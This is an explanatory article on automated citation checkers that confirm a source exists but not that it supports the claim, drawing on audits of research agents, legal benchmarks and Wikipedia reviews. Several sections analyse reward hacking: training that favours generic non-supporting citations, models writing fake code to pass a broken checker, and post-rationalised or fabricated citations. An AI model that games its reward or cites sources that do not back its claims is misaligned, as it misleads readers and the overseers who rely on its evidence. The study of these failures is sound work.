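# When automated checkers verify that evidence exists rather than that it supports the claim

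## What an automated checker establishes when it accepts evidence

An automated checker is a program, or a second AI model, that accepts or rejects a piece of evidence without human review. Developers use checkers to screen finished work, for example by opening the links in a report, running the tests on a program, or compiling a formal proof. They also use checkers in training, where the checker's verdict becomes the score that a model learns to raise. In both cases the checker tends to test whatever is easy to test, such as whether a cited paper exists. A reader wants to know whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it, which is much harder to check.

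*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a language model's answer to a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The model wrote that efficacy had stayed at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a record in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The record exists, but it belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the model had even named the correct trial in its text, so the only fault was that the cited source did not support the claim. Jeong also audited 4,863 citations from three models. Only 0.7% of the identifiers led to nothing. Of those that led to a real paper, 15.9% did not support the claim according to one judging model, and 10.6% according to another. A small spot check by people without medical training flagged fewer still, so the exact rate is uncertain. By either model's figure, citations to real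 papers that do not support the claim outnumber those that lead to nothing by more than ten to one.

An existence check tests whether evidence is real and well formed, whatever its content. A support check tests whether the evidence, if true, establishes the claim, a relation logicians call entailment. A language model usually performs the support check. Fabricated evidence, such as a citation to an invented paper, refers to nothing real. Non-supporting evidence is real but does not establish the claim it is cited for, so an existence check accepts it.

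### Where citations come from

A large language model generates text from patterns learned in training, and without help it will also generate plausible references to sources that don't exist. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input before the model writes and cites. In a search agent, the model controls when to search and what to search for, and sometimes runs dozens of searches before it writes.

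*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that write the answer first and look for matching sources afterwards. A citation from such a system may be accurate, but it cannot show where the answer came from.

### Six questions about a citation

In an invented example, an answer to the question of whether walking lowers blood pressure makes ten claims, each with one citation. The table lists six questions about those citations, from the weakest test to the strongest, and shows how many claims pass each one and all those above it.

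| Question | Claims still passing | What drops out at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Is the citation well formed? | 9 of 10 | "A recent Finnish study", with no title or identifier |
| Does the source exist? | 8 | An identifier in the right format that belongs to no paper |
| Did the model retrieve it? | 7 | A real trial that the model recalled from training and never looked up |
| Is it on the topic? | 6 | A retrieved paper about knee surgery |
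| Does it support the claim? | 4 | A trial that found a drop of 4 points where the answer claims 8; a trial of patients on medication, cited for a claim about all adults |
| Did the answer rely on it? | 3 | A source that agrees with a claim the model would have written anyway |

A developer who checks only that the sources exist would score this answer at 80%, but the score falls to 40% by the fifth question. The retrieval question differs slightly from the others because it concerns provenance. The trial that the model recalled from training does support its claim, so a checker that tested only for support would pass five claims instead of four.

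An automated checker can be wrong even about whether a source exists. Jeong's first pass counted temporary refusals by an overloaded database as missing records, which inflated the fabrication rate more than tenfold. A link can also fail because of a paywall or a timeout, so a failed check does not prove that the model invented the source. When a check passes, it establishes only that the lookup returned something.

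Retrieval is easier to test if the developer has kept a log. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares the identifier of each cited passage with the list of passages that the search returned. This test requires no judgement, and Liu, Cui and colleagues state explicitly that passing it does not establish that the passage entails the claim.

Matching identifiers can't show whether a source is on topic or supports a claim, so developers mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the claim and the source and returns a verdict. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies three tests to each citation, described as a hierarchy of increasing difficulty. A program checks whether the link opens, a judge decides whether the page is on topic, and a judge decides whether it supports the specific facts. LLM judges have known biases, including favoring longer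 answers and text like their own, so Onweller and colleagues calibrated the fact-checking judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

Automated judges also confuse being on topic with supporting the claim unless their instructions separate the two. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), judges rated relevance partly by whether the page offered supporting information, which overlaps with the separate test of factual support. Their disagreements about relevance came most often from this overlap, on pages that were on the right topic but wrong on the facts. The prompt for checking legal citations in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) makes the distinction explicit. Under its rules, a source counts as support only if it supports the specific claim, "not merely if it discusses the same area of law", and a citation fails if the words it quotes do not appear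 on the cited page.

Support has more than one part. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores each citation in Chinese legal research reports for existence, fidelity and applicability. Fidelity means that the report describes the source accurately, including its conditions and exceptions. Applicability means that the source supports the claim being made, rather than a narrower or related one. The paper multiplies the three scores, so an accurate description of a real statute earns nothing if the statute does not apply.

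Reading the source cannot settle the last question, reliance, because it is about the model's process. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected what the model wrote. To test the third condition, they took short phrases that the model Command R+ had cited, typically two to four tokens long, and appended them to other documents where the phrases had no factual context. They then ran the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant to the question but had not been cited before. They interpret this as post-rationalisation, in which the model already has its answer and then looks for a document to cite for it. The 57% is a rate for planted text in a single model, so it does not mean that 57%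 of ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

Evidence other than citations can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a proof checker such as Lean certifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. A code test passes when a program gives the expected output on the inputs the test's author chose, but those inputs may not test the actual requirement. A reward model, trained on people's preferences to predict which output a rater would favour, can score an answer highly for having citations, whether or not they support it.

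### Filtering changes the mix without changing the model

Suppose 50% of a model's citations support their claims, 20% are real but don't support them, and 30% are fabricated. A developer adds an existence check and deletes the citations that fail. Out of 100 citations, 70 remain, and 20 of those are non-supporting, so the non-supporting share rises from 20% to 28.6%.

The filter doesn't change what the model writes, but the reader is better off because 71.4% of the citations now hold up instead of 50%. The remaining bad citations all point to real sources that don't support the claim. Their share of the citations has risen from 20% to 28.6%, so someone who didn't know about the filter might well conclude that the model had learned to misuse real sources.

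Li and colleagues had a language model revise 72 legal reports using only the results of an existence check. The average existence score rose from 0.911 to 0.998, while applicability fell from 0.875 to 0.867. That drop is too small to draw conclusions from, but applicability clearly did not rise along with existence. When the model also received the findings on fidelity and applicability, applicability reached 0.929.

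### Training on an existence check

Training by reward works on samples. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a checker gives each a number, the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage of answer i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a tiny constant)

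Suppose the reward is 1 if every cited source exists and 0 otherwise, and three out of four answers pass. Subtracting the mean of 0.75 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.43 gives each passing answer an advantage of +0.58 and the failing one −1.73. All three passing answers get +0.58 even if only one of them cites sources that support its claims. Once all four answers pass, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no further training signal.

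Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out where training on a pass/fail reward ought to end up. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write a(y) for the starting model's probability of output y, v(y) for the reward, and β for the weight of the penalty. The ideal result of training then gives each output a probability proportional to

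a(y) · e^(v(y)/β)

This multiplies every passing output by the same factor, so the ratio of supporting to non-supporting citations stays at five to two. If we treat the three kinds of citation above as three outputs, β = 1 gives 61.7% supporting, 24.7% non-supporting and 13.6% fabricated, while β = 0.5 gives 67.5%, 27.0% and 5.5%. As β shrinks towards zero, the mix approaches 71.4%, 28.6% and 0%, the same mix the filter produced. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model.

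By itself, an existence reward scores a real citation the same whether or not it supports the claim. The ratio of non-supporting to supporting citations can test whether training has shifted the balance between them. A rise in the non-supporting share of all citations shows very little, because that share also rises when fabricated citations disappear.

Real training may not preserve the five-to-two ratio. Without the KL penalty, the reward is the same for any mix of passing outputs. Even with the penalty, Dymetman argues, a model that cannot represent the ideal mix exactly tends to collapse onto a handful of passing outputs as β falls, and those could be good or bad citations.

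The indifference ends when one kind of real citation passes the check more reliably than another. Suppose the model can cite a generic source, such as a famous review whose identifier it reproduces almost perfectly, and pass the existence check 95% of the time. If it tries to cite the specific paper that supports the claim, it sometimes garbles the identifier or cites a page that will not load, and it passes 60% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.95 and 0.60. In a group split evenly between the two, the generic citations average 0.175 above the mean and the specific ones 0.175 below, so training favours the generic source even though it does not support the claim. Under Dymetman's formula with β = 0.1, a model that began with five attempts at the supporting paper for every two generic citations would end with about one attempt for every thirteen generic citations.

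Penalizing searches has the same effect. If generic and supporting citations both pass 95% of the time, but finding a supporting paper takes three searches, each of which reduces the reward by 0.05, then the supporting citation averages a reward of 0.80, while the generic one, which needs no search, averages 0.95.

This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward while doing worse on what it was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined it formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies, or ways of behaving, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that π′ scores higher than π on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns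 a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The citation example also meets the definition, with existence as the proxy and support as the true reward. The generic habit scores 0.95 on existence and 0 on support, while the specific habit scores 0.60 on both.

Calling a proxy hackable is a weak criticism, however, because nearly any proxy is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is allowed, two rewards can be unhackable only when one of them is constant. The definition also does not address whether training will find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

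Whether training finds the bad policy seems to depend on how much reward the checker's error gives and how often the model triggers it early in training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a checker they had deliberately broken so that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it but mostly still did the sums, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up output, and accuracy went to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Gupta and Joshi, who survey 58 studies of faulty checkers, report that the damage in these runs tracked the trigger's reward multiplied by its initial frequency.

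A model does not always exploit the gaps in a checker. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), as summarised in *Checking the Checkers*, examines errors already present in a published set of code tests rather than planted ones. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and over 800 training steps the model did not drift towards the wrong programs that the tests accepted.

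### Three kinds of finding

Three findings are easy to run together here, and they need different evidence.

- **A gap exists.** Some outputs pass the check although their evidence does not support the claim. An audit of finished outputs is enough to show this, and Jeong's is one.
- **A reward prefers outputs in the gap.** It gives them a higher score than comparable outputs whose evidence does support the claim. Researchers can test this by editing outputs and scoring them again, with no training at all, as Liu and colleagues did for a search agent's reward.
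- **Training moved a model into the gap.** Non-supporting evidence became more common relative to supporting evidence, and the reward was the cause. This takes measurements before and after training, and preferably two runs that differ only in the reward. One experiment in formal mathematics trained a model on a reward for compiling and nothing else.

The third finding does not fit neatly with the standard in *Correlated Proxies*. Suppose the starting model's citations are again 50% supporting, 20% non-supporting and 30% fabricated, and training changes these shares to 55%, 45% and zero. Under that standard no hacking has occurred, because the supporting share has risen. Yet there are now about 0.8 non-supporting citations for every supporting one, up from 0.4, and deleting the starting model's fabricated citations would have left 71.4% supporting.

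Cause is the hardest part to establish. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking to fabricated citations and compares models at successive stages of training, but concludes only "possibly, but not proven". Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same pattern, and Naboulsi did not test this by changing the reward during training.

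## AI research reports whose links open but do not support the text

A deep research agent turns many web searches into a long report with links. In May 2026 Onweller and colleagues audited such reports from 14 language models, using questions from two public collections, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. They applied their link, relevance and fact-checking tests to every citation.

Before a program can score a citation, it has to work out which sentences the citation belongs to. The parser breaks the report's formatting into a tree, discards blocks of code, and collects every link, including numbered references, footnotes and links in the text. It then splits the text into sentences and assigns each link to the sentence it follows and any uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Three sentences with one link at the end therefore become three pairs of claim and source. Onweller and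 colleagues chose this rule because models often put one reference after several related claims. If the link was meant only for the last sentence, the other two pairs may wrongly fail, so the rule probably lowers some scores.

A program then fetches each page. The link test gives 1 if the page returns content and 0 if it returns an error, times out or blocks the program. For the relevance test, an LLM judge reads the claim and up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether the two share a topic. For the fact check, a judge compares facts, numbers and dates. It gives 1 if the page supports the claim or is consistent with it, and 0 if the page contradicts the claim, does not mention it or leaves it uncertain.

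| Model | Link works | On topic | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open weights) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All eleven closed models scored above 94% on links and above 80% on relevance, but between 39% and 77% on the fact check. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks. It ranked second of the 14 models on relevance but tenth on facts, so a developer who looked only at links and relevance would overrate it. The three open-weight models often failed to produce a report with citations.

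Onweller and colleagues describe 130 questions, but their table may cover only 30. The rates at which models produced a cited report (16.7%, 83.3%, 96.7% and so on) all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 30, and several of them are impossible with 130.

### More searching, fewer supported claims

Onweller and colleagues also held the model fixed and varied how many tool calls it could make. As the number rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed the fact check fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop was 42 percentage points, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

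Their explanation is information overload, meaning that the more pages a model has read, the more easily it attributes a fact to the wrong one. But GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between two calls and ten, then only 9 more between ten and a hundred, which is an odd pattern for overload. A report based on more searches may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support than general ones. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to keep the claims the same and vary only the amount of material the model had read.

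### Repairing dead links

Checking that sources exist makes the most sense for a model that has no search tool. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four such models for references on 144 questions and looked up all 17,443 results in two scholarly databases. At best, they could match 47.5% of a model's references to real publications. Even the invented references were well formed. When they asked for recent work only, nearly all of Claude Sonnet's references were from the permitted years, but the share they could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9%.

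Far fewer links are dead when models can search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that between 5% and 18% of links from ten search models and research agents did not resolve, depending on the system. The researchers looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed a link as stale if the archive held a copy, meaning that the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it did not. Between 3% and 13% of all links were classed as hallucinated, but this label is an inference, because the archive has never saved some real pages.

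The two audits also define a dead link differently. Onweller and colleagues count a page that blocks their program as a failure. Rao and colleagues exclude "forbidden" responses, which academic publishers often send to automated programs. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 383 such pages in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites.

Rao and colleagues then built a tool, urlhealth, that reports whether a link is live, dead, probably hallucinated or impossible to classify. They gave it to three models, which could check their own links and revise their answers over several rounds. On 435 questions, the share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that had already been rejected, sometimes for up to 14 rounds.

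The repair is a little less complete than those figures suggest. The breakdown of GPT-5.1's final links lists 1.8% as probably hallucinated, which seems inconsistent with a total of 0.6%, and the tool could not classify another 19.7%. GPT-5.1 also gave about 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the main experiment, so some of the improvement may come from dropping links instead of correcting them.

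Rao and colleagues report only the status of each link after the repair, not whether the repaired citations supported their claims. They call existence "a logically prior question" to support. When the tool rejects a link, the model has already written the sentence. It might then find the intended page or attach any live page on the same subject, and both count as a successful repair. Checking whether the same claims were supported before and after the repair would show which happened more often. The nearest evidence is Li and colleagues' revision of Chinese legal reports, where existence rose but applicability did not.

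### When the right source is in the list

A citation can fail because nothing the system found supports the claim, or because the model linked to the wrong item in its own list. Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, separate these cases by comparing every statement with every source the system listed. They fill in two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In grid C, a 1 means that the statement cites the source. In grid S, a 1 means that an LLM judge found that the source supports the statement. Two scores follow:

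citation accuracy = (cells that are 1 in both C and S) / (cells that are 1 in C)

citation thoroughness = (cells that are 1 in both C and S) / (cells that are 1 in S)

In the worked example, four of an answer's seven citations point to a supporting source, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The judge finds ten supporting pairs in the whole grid, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 4/10.

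Venkit and colleagues ran 303 questions through public systems as they stood in August 2025. Citation accuracy for the deep research agents ranged from about 40% to 80%, and GPT-5's agent scored highest at 79.1%. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31.4%. They also found that systems often cited an irrelevant page when their source list included one that supported the claim.

Some results are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's research agent scored 58.0% on citation accuracy, although the judge found no support in any listed source for 97.5% of its relevant statements. For both figures to be correct, nearly all its accurate citations would have to be attached to statements the judge classed as irrelevant to the question.

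A citation to the wrong passage may be fixable by linking the claim to a different one. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, used a simple keyword ranking to choose the new passage. The ranking put the correct passage first 69% of the time on a set of questions with human-labelled answers. It helped much less with real outputs, where, for most of the genuinely unsupported claims, none of the passages given to the model contained the evidence.

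### Wikipedia articles checked by hand

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes a source check done by people. Wiki Education is a nonprofit that trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them university students. It used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to screen 3,078 articles created through its programs since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 articles, and about half the staff then spent a month comparing them with their sources.

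Invented references were expected, but only 7% of the flagged articles had them. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that the cited source did not contain the information attributed to it. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Even if every article with an invented reference also failed verification, about 60% of the flagged articles cited only real sources and still failed.

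Wiki Education does not describe a similar review of the 2,900 articles that Pangram did not flag. Students who write their own text also misread sources and attach references to the wrong sentences, so the review cannot show how much worse the AI-written articles were. In Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update about six months later, staff say that a Pangram flag correlates with a strong likelihood of failing verification, but they give no failure rate for unflagged text. They treat a flag as a reason to check the sources and say they have no good way to measure how much AI text the detector misses.

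Student edits made between 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT could serve as a comparison group. Researchers working with Wiki Education have run them through the same detector, which classed all of them as human. Checking a sample of those edits against their sources would give the missing baseline. The missing baseline matters less for judging what an existence check would catch, because most of the failures occurred in articles that such a check would have passed.

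### Misgrounded legal citations

Legal researchers call an answer misgrounded when it cites a real authority that does not support it. According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), Magesh and colleagues (2025) show that legal research tools with retrieval give fewer incorrect or misgrounded answers, but still give some. The position paper gives the example of an answer that cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) for a 30-day deadline. The rule does set that deadline, but a party generally has 60 days to appeal in a civil case involving the United States government, so a claim that omits this exception is too broad.

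Legal citations are harder to check because the source must also have the authority to settle the point. A dissenting opinion may contain exactly the sentence a lawyer needs, but it does not state the law. An LLM judge that compares only the wording would accept the citation.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (August 2026) tests how well models detect such errors by corrupting genuine citations from court opinions and legal briefs. When the test replaced the cited case with one from an unrelated document, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When it changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a wrong page because it discussed the same legal topic. Even with its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions. Some of the models' misses may be due to errors in the test's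 expected answers, since legal analysts agreed with those answers only 84% to 88% of the time.

Checkers that catch more errors usually reject more valid citations too. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages (60.6%) but rejected 34.9% of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and rejected 4.1%. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a separate benchmark of legal briefs with planted errors, in which the most sensitive checker found 83% of the errors but flagged more valid citations than incorrect ones. This can happen even with a low rate of false alarms. If 100 out of 1,000 citations are wrong, a checker that finds 83 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900 produces 90 false alarms.

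### How far to trust a support score

An LLM judge that makes errors in both directions distorts the support score it reports. Let s be the true share of citations that support their claims, a the share of supporting citations that the judge accepts, and b the share of non-supporting citations that it accepts. Then

reported score = s · a + (1 − s) · b

GPT-5.4's reported score was 47.7%. If the judge were lenient, accepting 90% of supporting citations and 20% of the others, the true share of supporting citations would be about 40%. If it were strict, accepting 60% and 5%, the true share would be about 78%. Onweller and colleagues published no agreement rate from their hand review of the judge, so its actual acceptance rates are unknown. Venkit and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 100 cases and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate.

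Goo and colleagues ran five judges on the same outputs from four open-weight models, and the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18% depending on the judge. Three of the judges also scored a sample of 300 cited sentences. They mostly agreed on which citations were sound, but one judge accepted between 60% and 80% of the citations that another had flagged.

Goo and colleagues tested the judges on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages. AttrScore-3B, the most lenient judge, accepted 90% of the supporting passages and rejected 54% of the non-supporting ones. The strictest, a DeBERTa model trained to detect entailment, accepted only 25% of the supporting passages and rejected 97% of the non-supporting ones. These error rates do not carry over to the models' own outputs. If they did, the DeBERTa judge would flag at least 75% of any set of citations,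 even a perfect one, but it flagged no more than about 18% of the real outputs.

The same problem limits the guard that Goo and colleagues built to catch a chosen proportion of unsupported citations. It takes the judge's scores for citations that people have labelled unsupported, sorts them from lowest to highest, and picks a cut-off. With 99 such citations and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th score, and the guard flags every new citation that scores at or below it. The guarantee holds if new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set their cut-off using unrelated passages from the same paper as the correct passage, which are fairly easy to reject. On harder cases, where people had judged that an on-topic passage did not support the claim, a cut-off meant to catch 90% caught 37%.

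Judges also need the whole source. Goo and colleagues found that cutting a passage to its opening section inflates the share of claims judged unsupported severalfold. Onweller and colleagues allowed 5,000 characters for their relevance test. If their fact-checking judge had the same limit, it would have failed any claim whose evidence came later on the page.

Human experts are not necessarily better. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI research reports in their own fields. Hidden among these were test claims with known answers, many of them real sentences with an error inserted. The specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right. About four-fifths of the test claims were unsupported, so rejecting them all would have scored about 80% on a two-way choice between supported and unsupported.

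That is a poor result, but the task was harder than reading one cited page. Huang and colleagues tested whether each claim held up against the wider scientific literature, and checking one could take hours. The specialists did much better when they reviewed AI checkers' verdicts and the reasons for them, reaching 90.9% after three rounds of review. Specialists abandoned a correct answer because of a wrong AI verdict in only 2.8% of the decisions Huang and colleagues analysed.

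The exact support rates in these audits therefore deserve little confidence, and comparing rates across studies is nearly meaningless. The gap between how many links open and how many support the text is better established. Even under the strict judge in the example above, 22% of GPT-5.4's citations lack support, although virtually all its links open. Wiki Education's staff found the same pattern by reading the sources themselves.

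### Possible causes

Part of the gap seems to come from the software around the model. A deep research system often divides the work among several agents, with one summarising web pages, another writing notes and an orchestrator assembling the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems by comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. Agents that summarised a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of their sentences, while an agent in Nvidia's AI-Q that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%.

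The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a link or relying on a note that never had one. These figures are approximate, since the method behind them matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. Hirsch and colleagues also improved citations without retraining any model. They told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and replaced the intermediate notes with excerpts from the original pages, which raised the share of claims supported by their citations by about 5 percentage points.

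The experiment with tool calls supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 had the same training whether it made two calls or 150, yet its fact-check score ranged from 79% to 17%. Training could still have made the model more prone to errors in long reports, or too likely to put a link after every sentence. Developers might have rewarded working links, or used human raters who liked seeing citations. These audits examine only finished systems, so they show that the gap exists but not whether training caused it.

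## Rewarding citations for their form, their existence or their support

Training could still produce citations like these, depending partly on what the reward checks. Some rewards check only what a citation looks like, others check that the source exists, and a few check that it supports the claim. To compare them, suppose a model has written a claim without a source and could attach a real document to it, not knowing whether the document supports the claim. If attaching the document raises the expected reward, training will push the model to do so.

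### Real quotations, judged by people

*Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick et al.) describes GopherCite, a question-answering model that DeepMind built in 2022. The model wrote an answer, named a document and quoted from it. During the quotation, the software allowed only words that continued a passage in that document, so the model could not invent a quotation.

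Menick and colleagues had human raters compare pairs of answers and mark whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. A reward model trained on the raters' preferences then supplied the training reward. Every quotation was genuine, but in the final tests raters found that only 80% of answers to factual questions, and 67% of answers to questions that needed an explanation, were both plausible and supported.

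### Citation recall and precision

Human raters are too slow to score every answer in a long training run. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao, Yen and colleagues, replaced them with a model trained to detect entailment. ALCE has two citation scores:

citation recall = (sentences entailed by their cited passages, joined together) / (all sentences)

citation precision = (citations that help to support their sentence) / (all citations)

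A citation counts towards precision only if the cited passages together support the sentence, and the cited passage either entails the sentence by itself or is needed for the others to entail it. If a sentence cites one passage that entails it and another on an unrelated subject, the sentence counts towards recall but only the first citation counts towards precision. If two passages each entail the sentence, both citations count, even though one would have been enough.

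*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turned these scores into rewards. Each sentence earns 0.2 if its cited passages entail it and loses 0.2 if they do not. Each citation also earns or loses 0.2, depending on whether it helps support the sentence. A separate reward covers the answer's correctness.

With these numbers, a sentence scores −0.2 with no citation, −0.4 with one irrelevant citation, and +0.4 with one supporting citation. If a document has probability p of supporting the sentence, citing it gives an expected score of 0.8p − 0.4, which exceeds −0.2 only when p is above 25%. Adding an irrelevant citation to a supported sentence lowers the score by 0.2. But a second passage that entails the sentence adds 0.2, because the rewards are summed rather than averaged, so a model could raise its score by citing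 more sources that agree.

Huang, Hu and colleagues first taught a small model, Llama 2 7B, to cite by training it on answers written by ChatGPT. They then used the rewards in two steps, fine-tuning the model on its own best-scoring answers and then applying reinforcement learning. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, citation recall rose from 49.7% to 60.9% over these steps and precision from 45.7% to 60.2%. The same automatic functions computed both the rewards and these test scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what the entailment model accepts.

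They also read 30 answers from the trained model and reported percentages that correspond to 19 citation errors. In 12, the model misread or wrongly combined its passages; in six, it cited irrelevant passages; and in one, it confused the passage numbers. Some of the irrelevant citations appeared when no retrieved passage was useful and the model answered from memory. There was no matching count from before training, so we cannot tell whether training made this habit more common.

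One comparison changes only the reward. On the question set ASQA, a model trained only for correct answers had a citation recall of 49.5%, compared with 77.7% for a model trained on all three rewards. But its citation precision was 67.5%, almost the same as the starting model's 68.0%. Its citations were about as good as before training, so its lower recall must have come mostly from sentences with no citation at all.

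### Rewarding the look of a citation

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a reward that did not even check whether cited cases existed, so an invented case counted as much as a real one. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on yes-or-no legal questions and scored its answers on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length, with citations weighted most heavily. They did not score whether the answers were correct.

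On 320 test questions, citation patterns rose from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer. Answers also grew from 107 to 193 words, but this explains only part of the increase, since citations per hundred words rose sixfold. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Almost all of the drop came from answers that lacked the final line where the model was supposed to write yes or no. Answers had grown to fill the 256-token limit, which may have cut that line off, but the model may also have learned to avoid giving a definite answer. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

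A separate set of 84 answers contained 12 case names, eight of them distinct. All 12 passed a structural check, which requires only that each party's name have at least three characters. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. "Bowers v. Hardy" looks like a distorted version of *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a 1986 Supreme Court case.

Some of the other odd names may be extraction errors. The program keeps only one word per party, so "Shoe v. Washington" is probably the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*. Sahoo and Shenk warn that each name needs checking against the full answer and a case database before anyone calls it a hallucination, so the number of invented cases is unknown.

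This was a single training run, but the model clearly learned to produce more text that looks like citations. Sahoo and Shenk propose counting only citations that a case-law database recognises. That would remove the reward for "Boxx v. Long" if no such case exists, but it would still reward a model for citing a real but irrelevant case, such as *Bowers v. Hardwick* in an answer about tax.

### An existence check alongside a support score

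Thomson Reuters uses both kinds of check. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained open-weight models further for legal, tax and news research. One reward, validity, is the share of cited authorities that the software can find in a database. Chen, Parker and colleagues call it a "pure existence check". It accepts a real case even if the model never looked it up, a gap that Liu and colleagues tested in another agent's reward.

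To compute the support score, called factuality, an LLM judge splits each paragraph into claims and compares them with the documents cited in that paragraph. Each claim then receives a weight, and the score is the average over all claims.

| Verdict on the claim | Weight |
|---|---|
| Entailed by the cited documents | 1.0 |
| Partly entailed | 0.5 |
| Uncited | 0.1 |
| Cited document irrelevant | 0.05 |
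| Contradicted | 0.0 |

A second judge can promote an uncited or irrelevant claim to "entailed" if it follows from claims that the first judge has already verified.

On factuality alone, a citation that is certain to be irrelevant does not pay. It moves the claim from 0.1 to 0.05. But the penalty is tiny compared with the prize for a lucky guess. If a document has probability p of entailing the claim and is otherwise irrelevant, attaching it gives an expected weight of

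p · 1.0 + (1 − p) · 0.05

This exceeds 0.1 when p is above 1/19, or about 5.3%. A model that maximised this score would attach a source even if it thought the source had only a one-in-ten chance of supporting the claim. Even the small penalty may not always apply, because the written rules also label a claim "uncited" when none of the evidence supports it.

The other citation rewards make padding more attractive. One of them, diversity, is meant to stop a model from citing the same easily found source over and over:

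diversity = (number of different authorities) / (sum, over those authorities, of the square root of the number of times the report cites each)

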